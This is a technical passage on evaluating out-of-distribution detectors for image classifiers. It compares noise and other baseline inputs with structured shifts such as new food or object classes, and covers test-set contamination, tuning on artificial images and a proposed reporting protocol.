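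| Detector | Near | Far | Extreme | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram matrices | 35.7%, 0.881 | 19.8%, 0.940 | 0.0%, 1.000 | 0.4%, 0.999 |
| ATS | 66.3%, 0.764 | 48.9%, 0.860 | 0.8%, 0.998 | 13.1%, 0.956 |
| ViM | 45.4%, 0.855 | 32.4%, 0.936 | 15.9%, 0.971 | 14.1%, 0.964 |
| Nearest neighbour | 43.8%, 0.843 | 33.6%, 0.925 | 18.9%, 0.963 | 20.3%, 0.940 |
| Mahalanobis | 48.2%, 0.823 | 36.9%, 0.878 | 20.4%, 0.922 | 23.7%, 0.897 |
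| Energy | 59.8%, 0.776 | 48.6%, 0.847 | 55.5%, 0.693 | 53.8%, 0.693 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 68.8%, 0.799 | 60.7%, 0.859 | 57.2%, 0.810 | 62.4%, 0.777 |

All 22 detectors have a higher AUROC on far-OOD than on near-OOD images, so the single scale works for images from the sorting machine, but not for other images. Only seven detectors do better on both the extreme and the synthetic images than on the far-OOD objects, and 12 do worse on synthetic images than on near-OOD foods.

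By FPR95, however, only one of the 22 does worse on synthetic images than on near-OOD foods. Energy shows how the two metrics can disagree. It flags 46% of the synthetic images, and each of those scores as more anomalous than at least 95% of ID images. Because its overall AUROC is only 0.693, the 54% it accepts must score as more anomalous than an ID image in only 43% to 47% of pairs. The same calculation for near-OOD foods gives 63% to 66%. Accepted foods therefore still tend to score as slightly more anomalous than ID images, while accepted synthetic images tend to score as less anomalous.

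Individual runs also differ widely from the averages. The AUROC of energy has a standard deviation of 0.07 on near-OOD images and 0.26 on synthetic ones, so the 0.08 gap between the averages doesn't reliably predict the gap for a particular network. Training can also change which kind of image is easier to detect. On the almond task, maximum softmax probability with a small ConvNeXt trained from scratch had an AUROC of 0.731 on near-OOD images and 0.611 on synthetic ones. With a version pretrained on ImageNet, the figures were 0.877 and 0.939.

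Detector rankings transfer between near-OOD and synthetic images better than scores do. Across all 22 detectors, the rank correlation between FPR95 on the two types of image is 0.80. The main exception is ATS, which ranks 18th on near-OOD images and second on synthetic ones. Even the Gram-matrix detector, which ranks first on both, accepted 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts on the almond task with the convolutional network.

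The main results come from small networks in one industrial setting. Krumpl and colleagues tried larger networks only on the almond task, with six detectors. They tuned the adjustable detectors on non-food objects, which may favour those detectors on structured shift. Energy, ATS and the Gram-matrix detector had no settings to tune.

The ranking transfers much less well on ImageNet. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that, on most networks, relative Mahalanobis distance was the best or nearly the best detector of unfamiliar objects but failed several of their synthetic unit tests. CLIP, used without further training, did well on the synthetic images and poorly on the photographs. But in ICONIC-444, a similar CLIP detector had an AUROC of 0.437 on near-OOD foods and 0.096 on synthetic images. The sorting-machine images are unusual for CLIP, which learned from internet photographs and correctly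 named only 35% of the almond images. A good result on blank images therefore may not carry over to another ID dataset, even with the same kind of detector.

### What each kind of input changes

One possible explanation is that most baseline inputs, like noise, have unusual local statistics, such as how similar neighbouring pixels are, while a photo of a new kind of nut, taken with the same camera, has ordinary ones. A detector that mostly measures local statistics would catch those inputs and miss the nut.

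This would explain the results for ATS, because averaging an intermediate layer's activations keeps information about texture but discards most of it about location. It doesn't explain why energy does so badly on photographs from public collections, where the content and the local statistics both differ from the ID data. For confidence-based detectors, a more likely reason is that training does little to control the logits on inputs far from the training data.

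An experiment by Krumpl and colleagues also suggests that the two kinds of test measure different abilities. When they trained on fewer almond images, the average FPR95 worsened sharply on near-OOD and far-OOD images but much less on extreme and synthetic ones. Recognising an unfamiliar food seems to require detailed knowledge of the familiar ones, which is mostly unnecessary for recognising a striped image.

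The next table compares the baseline inputs. The matches in the last column are rough.

| Input | What it keeps | What it breaks | Closest real shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data with a false label | everything | nothing | none |
| Independent noise | the range of valid values | smoothness, shapes, objects | static from a broken sensor |
| Black, white or grey image | smoothness | contrast, texture, objects | covered lens, overexposure |
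| Stripes | flat areas, sharp borders | natural colours, objects | faulty sensor readout |
| Smooth noise | gradual changes of colour | edges, objects | lens badly out of focus |
| Swapped colour channels | shapes and edges | colours | software that reads the channels in the wrong order |
| Shuffled pixels | colours | smoothness, shapes | scrambled file |
| Jigsaw | detail inside each piece | layout | image blocks that arrive out of order |
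| Shuffled words | vocabulary, often the topic | grammar | faulty text extraction |
| Repeated token | a valid token | variety, meaning | stuck key, program caught in a loop |
| One shuffled table column | the values in every column | that column's link to the others | rows joined to the wrong records |
| Spectral noise | correlations between pairs of pixels | edges, objects | none obvious |
| Gaussian feature vectors | mean and covariance | clusters, heavy tails | none, since no real input may produce them |

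Most of the real shifts in the table are equipment or software faults. None is a new object class, hospital or topic, the kinds of shift that worry most operators of a working system. Observation delay on the moon lander is the closest to these, because every delayed reading is a real one.

### New classes against new appearances

Structured shifts can also be semantic or covariate, and *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) tried to separate the two. Earlier test sets for ImageNet-1K often took images of unfamiliar objects from other photograph collections, so a detector could succeed by detecting the change of source. *ImageNet-OOD* instead uses 31,807 images in 637 classes from ImageNet-21K, which went through the same collection process as the ID images.

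They removed the ID classes along with their broader and narrower categories, since a photograph labelled "frozen dessert" may well show the ID class "ice cream". They also removed all living things, because ImageNet's category tree is inconsistent about them. Finally, they spent 20 hours choosing classes that a person could tell apart from the ID ones, excluding violas, for example, because they look like violins. They spent another six hours checking for mislabelled images.

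For covariate shift, Yang and colleagues used ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet-1K classes in other forms, such as drawings. ImageNet-R and the set of unfamiliar objects might differ in how far they are from the ID data, so the team measured that distance with a separate network trained on other photographs. They divided each set into 100 groups of similar distance and computed an AUROC for each group. At the same distance, newer detectors such as ViM responded more strongly to familiar objects in a new style than to unfamiliar objects in the usual style.

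When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier's confidence that it was an ostrich only dropped from 1.00 to 0.98. But the photograph's ViM score moved about 38 percentiles towards the anomalous end of the scores for ImageNet-OOD images.

Yang and colleagues also ran the detectors on untrained networks with random weights, and the detectors still responded strongly to covariate shift. An untrained network has not learned any objects, but its random filters respond to local statistics, so this result fits the idea that detectors can react to appearance without recognising content. It also suggests testing baseline inputs on an untrained network as a control. If a detector can already separate noise from photographs there, its success on noise with a trained network is weak evidence of what that network has learned.

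On new classes, the newer detectors in the study barely improved on maximum softmax probability. Later tests on the same images don't suggest that larger networks have solved the problem. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and ImageNet-OOD images. Even with features from a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than five points below perfect.

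### Familiar objects in OOD test sets

One clear advantage of baseline inputs over structured test sets is that the tester usually knows they contain nothing familiar. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of a dozen OOD sets for ImageNet-1K, leaving unclear cases out of the count. They found ID objects in 59.5% of the images from Places, a set of scenes, and 57.0% from Species, a set of living things. The rate was 25.6% for Textures and only 2.5% for a set of plants.

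Some of the class labels overlapped, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet-1K. Other images included a familiar object incidentally, such as an aeroplane in a photograph labelled "sky".

This limits how well any detector can do. Suppose a detector separates the truly unfamiliar Places images perfectly but gives the contaminated ones the same scores as ordinary ID photographs, as it should. Its AUROC is

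$$0.405\times 1+0.595\times 0.5\approx 0.70,$$

and its FPR95 is $0.595\times 95\%$, or about 57%. Contamination also shrinks the differences between detectors. If two detectors have AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.85 on the clean images, they would get about 0.68 and 0.64 on the full set.

Contamination can also penalise a better classifier. In one Places image of an empty desert road, a vision transformer recognised a roadside pole. Pole is an ID class, but the benchmark counted the model's confidence as an error. A weaker network recognised nothing in the image, and the benchmark counted its rejection as correct. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Species, FPR95 fell by 33.2 percentage points for Mahalanobis distance and by 25.6 for maximum softmax probability.

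A new dataset can avoid most of this through careful collection. Krumpl and colleagues recorded one class at a time, cleaned the machine between classes, and later checked 63,936 images by hand. They found 25 unexpected objects, a rate of about 0.04%.

Unlike noise and blank images, inputs made from ID photographs can contain a familiar object. The channel-swapped images in ICONIC-444 still show ID foods, so the same question applies to them as to shuffles that preserve the label. A random shuffle of three channels also leaves the image unchanged one time in six. If Krumpl and colleagues had kept these unchanged images, a detector that accepts 95% of ID images would have to accept about 0.6% of the whole synthetic set. The Gram-matrix detector accepted only 0.4%, so Krumpl and colleagues probably excluded the unchanged images.

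### A familiar class in the fitting data

The opposite mistake is to label a class OOD after using it to fit the detector. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a case from testing a detector on scanned documents in the Tobacco collection. The detector switches off some of a network's attention heads in 25 different ways, records how the network's representation of the document changes, and computes a Mahalanobis distance from the resulting 77 numbers. With memos as the OOD class, the detector's AUROC was 0.326, well below chance.

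The network had trained on memos, and the detector's fitting data included them. To correct this, Balachandran deleted memos from both and retrained the network:

| AUROC on memos | Memos in training and fitting | Memos removed from both |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation detector | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis on the network's features | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.634 | 0.924 |
| Linear classifier that sees the OOD labels | 1.000 | 0.985 |

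The leak explains why the detector couldn't recognise memos as unfamiliar, but doesn't by itself explain why the AUROC was so far below 0.5. If a tester labelled each ID class OOD in turn and compared it with the others, the AUROCs would average 0.5, because a class that outscores another raises its own AUROC and lowers the other's by the same amount. Memos probably lay closer to the centre of the fitting data than most classes did. In a later experiment on CIFAR images, the better of two detectors had AUROCs between 0.25 and 0.78 on leaked classes, which fits this explanation.

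The last row of the table suggests a test for leaks. A class that the network trained on should be easy to identify with labels, even when an unsupervised detector can't distinguish it. Balachandran's rule flags a test set if the labelled classifier scores at least 0.95 and the best unsupervised detector scores below 0.65. It caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean sets.

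That false alarm was a CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10, where the unfamiliar classes are hard to detect. This was the only pair flagged among 24 standard image benchmark pairs, so this kind of leak seems uncommon in them. A more reliable way to check a suspicious result is to remove the class from the detector's fitting data and see whether the AUROC recovers. It did in all 20 matched comparisons, without retraining the network. Recovery identifies the leak, but the new AUROC is not a fair estimate for an unseen class, because the network was still trained on the removed class.

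### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues' broader objection, which would remain even with perfectly clean test sets, is that a classifier trained only on ID classes is the wrong tool for OOD detection. The task is to decide whether an input comes from a different distribution, but a feature-based detector measures whether the input's features are unusual, and a confidence-based detector measures whether the classifier is unsure which ID label to give.

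Li and colleagues argue that a classifier need not learn features that don't help to separate its own classes, so an unfamiliar object can have familiar features. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. When they then tested Mahalanobis distance on dogs, the AUROC was 0.537. The features of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats, because training hadn't required the network to tell them apart.

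They overstate when they call the errors of a linear classifier trained on both ID and OOD features irreducible, because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't, and earlier layers may retain information that the last layer has lost. The Gram-matrix detector uses earlier layers and did best on near-OOD foods in ICONIC-444, although it still accepted more than a third of them. Balachandran's results also suggest that the information needed to separate ID from OOD inputs is often present. On 19 clean test settings, a linear classifier trained with labels had AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, usually somewhat higher than the best unsupervised detector's.

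Li and colleagues next argue that even when the features differ between in-distribution and OOD inputs, a detector can't identify which features matter without OOD data. When they computed Mahalanobis distance using only the feature directions most useful for a particular OOD set, AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But the directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and plants. This is strong evidence that no single detector is best for every shift. It's less of a problem for an operator who knows which shifts are likely and can choose a detector for those.

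Confidence-based detectors have a different problem, because a classifier can be unsure how to label an ID image and confident about an OOD one. An ordinary ID photograph, for example, may show several objects and leave the classifier unsure which to name. When Li and colleagues tested how well confidence-based detectors separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD images, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Confidence-based detectors also performed no better than chance on Textures images labelled "striped", which are OOD.

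The striped images are a weaker example than they seem. Bitterwolf and colleagues had noticed that they often show zebras. Zebra is an ImageNet-1K class, so a classifier is right to be confident about some of them. A language example has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues found that a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 95% of the examples from SNLI, a different dataset for the same task. The model's labels still apply to those examples, so accepting them is a mistake only if the operator wants to detect covariate shift.

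### Why the usual remedies fall short

Li and colleagues also examine several attempts to fix these detectors. Training a network to make low-confidence predictions on sample outliers improved detection on most sets of new classes, but lowered the network's accuracy by more than ten points on familiar classes with a changed appearance. Bayesian methods, which measure uncertainty about a model's parameters, become less useful as ID data accumulate, because that uncertainty shrinks whether or not OOD inputs exist.

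Adding an "anything else" class addresses the right question, but how well it works depends on the examples used to train it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else" class. The network detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice.

A density model seems to avoid the problem by estimating $p(x)$ for the ID data directly. But by Bayes' rule, the probability that $x$ is OOD depends on a ratio,

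$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x\mid\text{ID})},$$

and the ID data say nothing about the numerator. In an example from Li and colleagues, ID values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD values follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. If the density model is exactly right, its score ranks values by their distance from 0, and the AUROC is 0.855. A model that wrongly puts the ID mean at minus infinity ranks larger values as more anomalous and gets 0.921. The worse description of the ID data gives the better detector.

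However, the wrong model scores higher only because the OOD values are on the right-hand side. If their mean were −2, the wrong model's AUROC would fall to 0.079, while the correct model's would still be 0.855. A tester who doesn't know the direction of the shift has good reason to prefer the correct model, even though it is not the best detector for either direction.

The ratio also helps explain why results on baseline inputs transfer poorly to structured shift. With a baseline input, the tester knows the numerator because the recipe for generating the input fixes it. For uniform noise, the numerator is the same for every possible image, so the ideal detector ranks images exactly as $-\log p(x)$ does. A good density model is therefore well suited to detecting uniform noise, but it may still assign a higher density to house numbers than to the photographs it was trained on. For black images,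 the ideal detector only has to check whether every pixel is black.

For a structured shift, the numerator is normally unknown. The test animals may differ from the ID classes in features the network happened to learn, while the next unfamiliar animal may not. Testing many classes and reporting each separately, as Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend, at least shows how much the result depends on the choice of class. The detector with the lowest average error in their tests had an FPR95 of 98% on Galápagos fur seals, which the network often mistook for sea lions.

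## Errors in choosing, tuning on and reporting baseline inputs

Even a well-designed baseline input can mislead testers if they average its results with results on photographs, use artificial images to choose a detector's settings, generate those images incorrectly, or conclude too much when a detector passes.

### Averaging noise with photographs

Suppose a benchmark has four sets of natural photographs and two sets of noise. Detector A has an AUROC of 0.85 on every photograph set and 0.70 on both noise sets. Detector B has 0.80 on the photographs and 1.00 on the noise. Their averages are

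$$\frac{4\times 0.85+2\times 0.70}{6}=0.800,\qquad \frac{4\times 0.80+2\times 1.00}{6}\approx 0.867.$$

A is better on every set of photographs, but B has the better average. If a share $w$ of the test sets is noise, A averages $0.85-0.15w$ and B averages $0.80+0.20w$, so B has the higher average when more than a seventh of the sets are noise. Whoever assembles the benchmark chooses that share, and noise sets are very easy to add.

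A published comparison shows a milder version of this. Outlier Exposure, a 2018 method by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, trains a classifier to give low confidence on a large collection of unrelated images. *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues, 2019) changes the training loss and reports that average FPR95 fell from 38.5% to 28.9% with CIFAR-100 as ID data. The paper treats OOD as the positive class, so FPR95 here is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD when 95% of OOD images are detected.

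| OOD set | Outlier Exposure | Modified version | Improvement in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 12.1% | 0.7% | 11.4 |
| Rademacher noise | 17.1% | 0.7% | 16.4 |
| Blobs | 12.1% | 1.3% | 10.8 |
| SVHN house numbers | 42.9% | 16.7% | 26.2 |
| Textures | 54.4% | 50.1% | 4.3 |
| Places | 49.8% | 47.8% | 2.0 |
| LSUN scenes | 57.5% | 56.6% | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 62.1% | 57.2% | 4.9 |

The new method is better on all eight sets, but the three artificial sets account for half of the total improvement, and house numbers account for another third. On the other four sets, the improvement averages 3.0 points. For someone who expects unfamiliar objects or scenes, that is a better estimate than the average of nearly 10 points across all eight sets.

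Recomputing the average without the baseline inputs can catch this error. Zhang and colleagues avoid it in their benchmark by reporting separate near-OOD and far-OOD averages and including no noise in either.

Pass-fail counts keep the two kinds of result separate. Under Bitterwolf and colleagues' rule, a detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. If A gives all noise images nearly the same score, an AUROC of 0.70 means that A accepts them all at the FPR95 threshold, so A fails both tests while B passes both. An operator whose camera often breaks might reasonably prefer B, but one with a reliable camera might prefer A, even though B has the better combined average.

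Another option is to report the worst result, which is 0.70 for A and 0.80 for B. This shows a single severe failure that a mean would hide. However, the minimum tends to fall as the tester adds sets, partly by chance, so it's only meaningful alongside the number of sets and the name of the worst one.

A fixed list of test sets can also miss the worst cases. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, used an image generator to search for house numbers that each detector would rate as normal. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, six detectors had AUROCs between 0.993 and 0.998 on ordinary house numbers, but between 0.17 and 0.89 on the images from the search.

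### Choosing settings on artificial images

Many detectors have settings that must be tuned, such as the size of ODIN's input shift. Zhang and colleagues list several earlier papers, including those that introduced ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, in which these settings were tuned on samples from the test sets. This makes results too optimistic, because an operator doesn't have samples of future inputs.

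Methods in the Outlier Exposure family choose settings on a separate validation set instead. Papadopoulos and colleagues had two settings, which control how strongly training pushes down confidence on outliers and how closely average confidence on ID images must match the training accuracy. They chose both on seven kinds of artificial image:

- uniform noise
- the pixel-by-pixel arithmetic mean of two ID images
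- the geometric mean of two ID images
- jigsaws of 16 patches
- ID images with speckle noise
- ID images with inverted colours
- ID images with shifted and reordered colour channels

(The paper seems to have swapped the names of the last two, since it describes its "inverted" images as having shifted and reordered channels.)

Choosing a detector's settings on tuning images is legitimate if those images don't closely resemble the test images. Here the tuning sets include uniform noise, and the test sets include Gaussian and Rademacher noise. No image appears in both, but a detector that responds to roughness would treat all three kinds of noise alike. The results on noise therefore partly reflect performance on the kind of input used for tuning, while the results on photographs don't have this problem. A tester can check how much this matters by removing uniform noise from the tuning data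 and choosing the settings again.

The tuning images should also be ones the operator wants to reject. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after speckle is added, and it may still show one after being cut into 16 pieces and shuffled. Under the label-based definition of OOD, tuning a detector to reject such images rewards false alarms.

Papadopoulos and colleagues searched for only two numbers between 0.03 and 0.09 in this experiment, which leaves little room to overfit. A detector with many adjustable settings could fit the peculiarities of the artificial images much more closely.

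Even real photographs used for tuning can resemble the test images. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues tune on 1,763 images from OpenImage-O and use the rest of that collection as one of their test sets. They keep the tuning and test classes apart, but the images still share a source. Training on outliers raises the same concern, because Zhang and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure helped mainly when the test images resembled the training outliers. On CIFAR-100, it had the best near-OOD AUROC in their comparison, 0.883, but several methods that used no outliers beat its far-OOD result of 0.814.

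### OD-test

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, designed a test around this problem. Their OD-test uses three datasets at a time:

1. Train the detector's underlying model on the ID dataset.
2. Choose one outlier dataset, and set the threshold and any other settings to separate it from held-out ID data.
3. Freeze everything and measure accuracy on fresh ID data and a different outlier dataset, in equal numbers.
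4. Repeat with every compatible combination and average the accuracies.

The outliers included digits, clothing, photographs of objects, uniform noise and Gaussian noise. Each detector went through 308 experiments, in which random guessing would score 50%.

Accuracy can show that a threshold tuned on one outlier set works poorly on another, which AUROC can't show because it doesn't use a threshold. Suppose ID inputs score between 0 and 1, noise scores about 10, and unfamiliar animals score about 2. A threshold of 5 separates ID inputs from noise perfectly but accepts every animal as ID. On an equal mix of ID inputs and animals, accuracy is therefore 50%, although the AUROC is 1.

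An ordinary classifier trained to separate the ID data from one outlier set was almost perfect on those two datasets, so testing on them alone would have made it look like an excellent OOD detector. On a third dataset, its accuracy averaged 68%.

Shafaei and colleagues also found that comparing an image's raw pixels with those of its nearest neighbours worked about as well as anything else on 28-by-28-pixel images, but was close to guessing on larger ones. ODIN was the best method on the larger images, with an average accuracy below 80%. These rankings are out of date because most of the detectors in current comparisons came later, but anyone who fits a detector to one outlier set still risks failing as the classifier did.

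OD-test still has the averaging problem because its overall score combines results on noise and photographs, even though Shafaei and colleagues expected noise to be much easier to separate from ImageNet than a new breed of dog would be.

### Gaussian noise as the only tuning set

A tester without real outliers could tune on noise alone. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, measured how well this works. Gaussian noise is one of two simple alternatives to their proposed method. For the noise images, they drew pixel values with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 32, 64 or 128, then clipped them to the range 0 to 255. The other alternative uses ID images with a small, almost invisible adversarial change that raises the classifier's error.

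The paper's own method removes some classes from the ID training data, retrains the classifier, and uses the removed classes as outliers. It repeats this with different random choices and picks the detector settings that work best on average. The tuned detector then runs on the original classifier, which was trained on all the classes.

The next table gives each detector's average AUROC over the natural test sets, calculated from the paper's results for each set. The first three detectors have one setting each. ReAct caps large activations, ASH removes small ones, and the nearest-neighbour detector uses a chosen number of neighbours. VRA and PLF reshape the activations more flexibly, with three and seven settings respectively.

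| Detector | CIFAR-100: noise | CIFAR-100: adversarial | CIFAR-100: removed classes | ImageNet-1K: noise | ImageNet-1K: adversarial | ImageNet-1K: removed classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.768 | 0.792 | 0.807 | 0.872 | 0.850 | 0.866 |
| ASH | 0.791 | 0.792 | 0.790 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 0.884 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.816 | 0.714 | 0.826 | 0.826 |
| VRA | 0.687 | 0.791 | 0.808 | 0.823 | 0.832 | 0.852 |
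| PLF | 0.676 | 0.801 | 0.809 | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.864 |

On CIFAR-100, VRA and PLF did 12 to 13 points worse when tuned on noise than when tuned on removed classes. Mondal and colleagues suggest that detectors with more settings can overfit to the artificial outliers. Many combinations of settings may also separate noise from ID data almost perfectly, leaving little basis for choosing among them. This second explanation would fit the unstable results with CIFAR-10 as ID data, where noise-tuned VRA had an AUROC of 0.717 on Places with a reported spread of ±0.162, compared with ±0.007 after tuning on removed classes.

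A good result in one setting does not guarantee a good result in another. The nearest-neighbour detector lost 11 points on ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50 network, mostly on photographs of plants and animals, but hardly any on CIFAR-100. Noise was the best of the three tuning sets for ReAct on ImageNet-1K and for ASH on a smaller ImageNet network.

The results vary by kind of test image, which the averages don't show. On ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, PLF tuned on noise did 5 points better on textures than PLF tuned on removed classes, but 9 points worse on a hard set of unfamiliar objects. The paper's text says that tuning on removed classes gave the best PLF result on all five test sets for this network, but its table shows this for only three, and noise tuning did better on the other two.

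Mondal and colleagues also had to choose the noise level. They tuned the detector at each level, tested it on fresh noise and kept the level with the best result. This favours the noise that is easiest to detect, which isn't necessarily the noise that gives the best settings for photographs.

Tuning on removed classes required 50 extra networks for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-1K, it gave PLF a far-OOD AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.953 after tuning on real outlier photographs, though the near-OOD result was slightly better. Tuning on noise takes much less computation, so it may be a reasonable fallback for a detector with one setting, provided that the tester checks the result on some structured shift.

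### Training a detector to reject noise

Some detectors learn from noise directly, as classifiers trained to separate ID data from noise. Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues (2026) examined this approach in *phepy* with three small examples. In one, the ID points lie along a straight line in a plane, and in another, around a distorted circle. In the third, the "haystack", the ID data have ten features, nine of which vary randomly while one stays constant. An input belongs to the ID data only if the constant feature has its usual value.

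Krumbiegel and colleagues trained a small neural network to separate ID points from random noise, but it failed to identify OOD inputs. They attribute the failure to overlap between the two training classes. The noise can fall among the ID points, so the network sees similar points with opposite labels.

In many dimensions, noise can also fail because almost none of it lands near the data. Imagine ID points along a straight line that crosses a square with sides of length 10, parallel to one side and well away from the edges. If noise fills the square evenly, 20% of it lands within a distance of 1 from the line. In a ten-dimensional cube with the same sides, the share is

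$$\frac{10\times V_9}{10^{10}}\approx 3\times 10^{-9},$$

where $V_9\approx 3.3$ is the volume of a nine-dimensional ball of radius 1. A million noise points would almost certainly include none that close. The training data then give the network no reason to prefer a tight boundary over one at a distance of 1, and it may accept everything in between.

A detector trained to separate photographs from noise might likewise learn only to measure roughness, and it would then accept jigsaws and unfamiliar animals.

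A tester can find the detector's boundary by blending real inputs with increasing proportions of noise and recording when the detector starts to flag them. Krumbiegel and colleagues run this kind of test on aerosol data, moving in steps from a Gaussian that matches the real mean and covariance to one with independent features.

Another experiment made outliers close to the data by moving ID-like points a short step in the direction that most increased a detector's error. A long step leaves the boundary loose, while a very short one produces outliers that overlap the ID data. An adjustment called t-poking shortens the step while the detector is confident about ID inputs and lengthens it when that confidence falls too low. In the toy examples, this pushed the outliers very close to the edge of the ID data. However, the directions came from an ideal reference detector, so this result is a best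 case.

For outliers that still overlap the ID data, they reduce the weight in training:

$$w(x)=1-\frac{f_{\text{ID}}(x)}{\max\bigl(f_{\text{ID}}(x),\,f_{\text{OOD}}(x)\bigr)}.$$

Here $f_{\text{ID}}$ and $f_{\text{OOD}}$ are the densities of the ID data and the artificial outliers. If $f_{\text{ID}}$ is 0.3 and $f_{\text{OOD}}$ is 0.4 at some point, an outlier there gets a weight of 0.25. If $f_{\text{ID}}$ is at least as high as $f_{\text{OOD}}$, the weight is zero.

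### Mistakes in generating the images

**Normalisation.** Suppose a network expects pixel values on the scale from 0 to 1 after subtracting 0.5 and dividing by 0.25. Valid inputs then run from −2 to 2. A tester who generates uniform noise can easily apply this step zero times or twice:

| What the tester does | Values the network receives | Equivalent brightness in an image |
|---|---|---|
| Draws from 0 to 1 and normalises once | −2 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
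| Draws from 0 to 1 and skips normalisation | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| Draws from 0 to 1 and normalises twice | −10 to 6 | −2 to 2 |
| Draws from −1 to 1 and skips normalisation | −1 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

Skipping the step in the second row produces a pale image with a quarter of the intended contrast. Neighbouring pixels differ by 0.083 on average, about as much as in a photograph, instead of 0.33. A detector that accepts this image hasn't failed the intended test. Normalising twice produces values that no image file can contain, and a detector may flag them for that reason alone.

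Papadopoulos and colleagues drew their uniform noise from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1, "depending on the input space of the classifier". They normalised their CIFAR images channel by channel, so neither range would match the valid inputs exactly if the noise went straight into the network. Recording the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation at the network's input would show whether the noise matched the valid inputs.

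Unclipped Gaussian noise, like double normalisation, can produce values outside the valid image range. The tester should report the share of such values, then clip them and run the test again. A large change in the result means the detector was responding to the out-of-range values.

**Missing 8-bit rounding.** Generated noise usually has many decimal places, while an image file stores pixel values in steps of 1/255. A rule that checked for those steps would separate the noise from the images perfectly without looking at their content. Rounding moves a 32-by-32 colour noise image by a distance of only about 0.06, compared with its distance of 16 from mid-grey, so it will probably have little effect on most networks. It matters more for faint patterns, such as smooth noise before stretching. Scoring the images before and after rounding shows whether it affects the detector.

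**Different file formats.** If the ID images are JPEG files and the noise is generated in memory and never saved, only the ID images have compression traces. Saving the noise as JPEG also changes it, because compression discards fine detail, which makes up most of independent noise. As with the resizing artefacts in older test sets, the remedy is to put ID images through the same conversion and check that their scores stay the same.

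**Unreported seeds.** A random seed fixes the sequence of random numbers a program uses. The choice of seed often matters little for independent noise, but it matters more for a fixed permutation or a handful of random colours, where one draw can decide the result. A paper should report the seeds used to generate the baseline inputs and to train the network, and how much the results vary over several of each.

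### Reading too much into a pass

If a detector accepts none of 10,000 noise images generated by one recipe, its true acceptance rate for that recipe is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to inputs from the same recipe, so it is a mistake to assume that the detector would catch at least as large a share of other OOD inputs, such as blank frames and especially unfamiliar animals.

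Detection results can be much better on noise than on photographs. With the CIFAR-100 network from Papadopoulos and colleagues, a threshold that caught 95% of the Gaussian noise falsely flagged 0.7% of ID images, while one that caught 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs falsely flagged 57.2%.

Calling noise a "worst case" is also a mistake, because inputs far from the real data are often the easiest to detect, and the hardest ones may differ from the ID data only in a small detail. A detector that handles noise can therefore still fail on inputs closer to the data. The worst case is the input on which the detector performs worst. Finding it takes a search like the one by Yoon and colleagues, and even that may miss a worse input.

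### A short reporting protocol

1. Before running the test, state the hypothesis and the expected result. Krumbiegel and colleagues do this for their aerosol data. They expect the detector to reject Gaussian noise with independent features, because the real features are related, but allow either verdict on a Gaussian with the real mean and covariance.
2. Publish the recipe, including the distribution, resolution, clipping, rounding, file format and seeds, and the range of values that reached the network.
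3. List every dataset used for training, tuning or setting the threshold, and point out any test set that closely resembles one of them.
4. Set the threshold on ID data and keep it fixed. Report the share of each baseline input that the detector accepts, along with the AUROC, and say which class counts as positive.
5. Report structured shifts separately, class by class where possible, after checking them for contamination. Give the number of failed baseline tests and name the worst.
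6. Repeat the test on several trained networks and report the spread.

The hypotheses can be brief:

| Input | Hypothesis | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data with a false label | the score ignores the difference that the label follows, such as time or resizing | AUROC close to 0.5 |
| Independent noise | the detector rejects images without smooth areas or objects | few images accepted |
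| Black, white and grey frames | the detector rejects the output of a covered or broken camera | no images accepted |
| Shuffled pixels | the score depends on arrangement as well as colour | shuffled copies score as more anomalous than the originals |
| Jigsaws and shuffled words | the detector flags a broken arrangement, if the operator wants that | few inputs accepted, reported with the classifier's accuracy on them |
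| Matched-statistics samples | the score depends on more than the matched statistics | AUROC clearly different from 0.5 |
| A named new class or condition | the detector recognises that particular shift | few inputs accepted |
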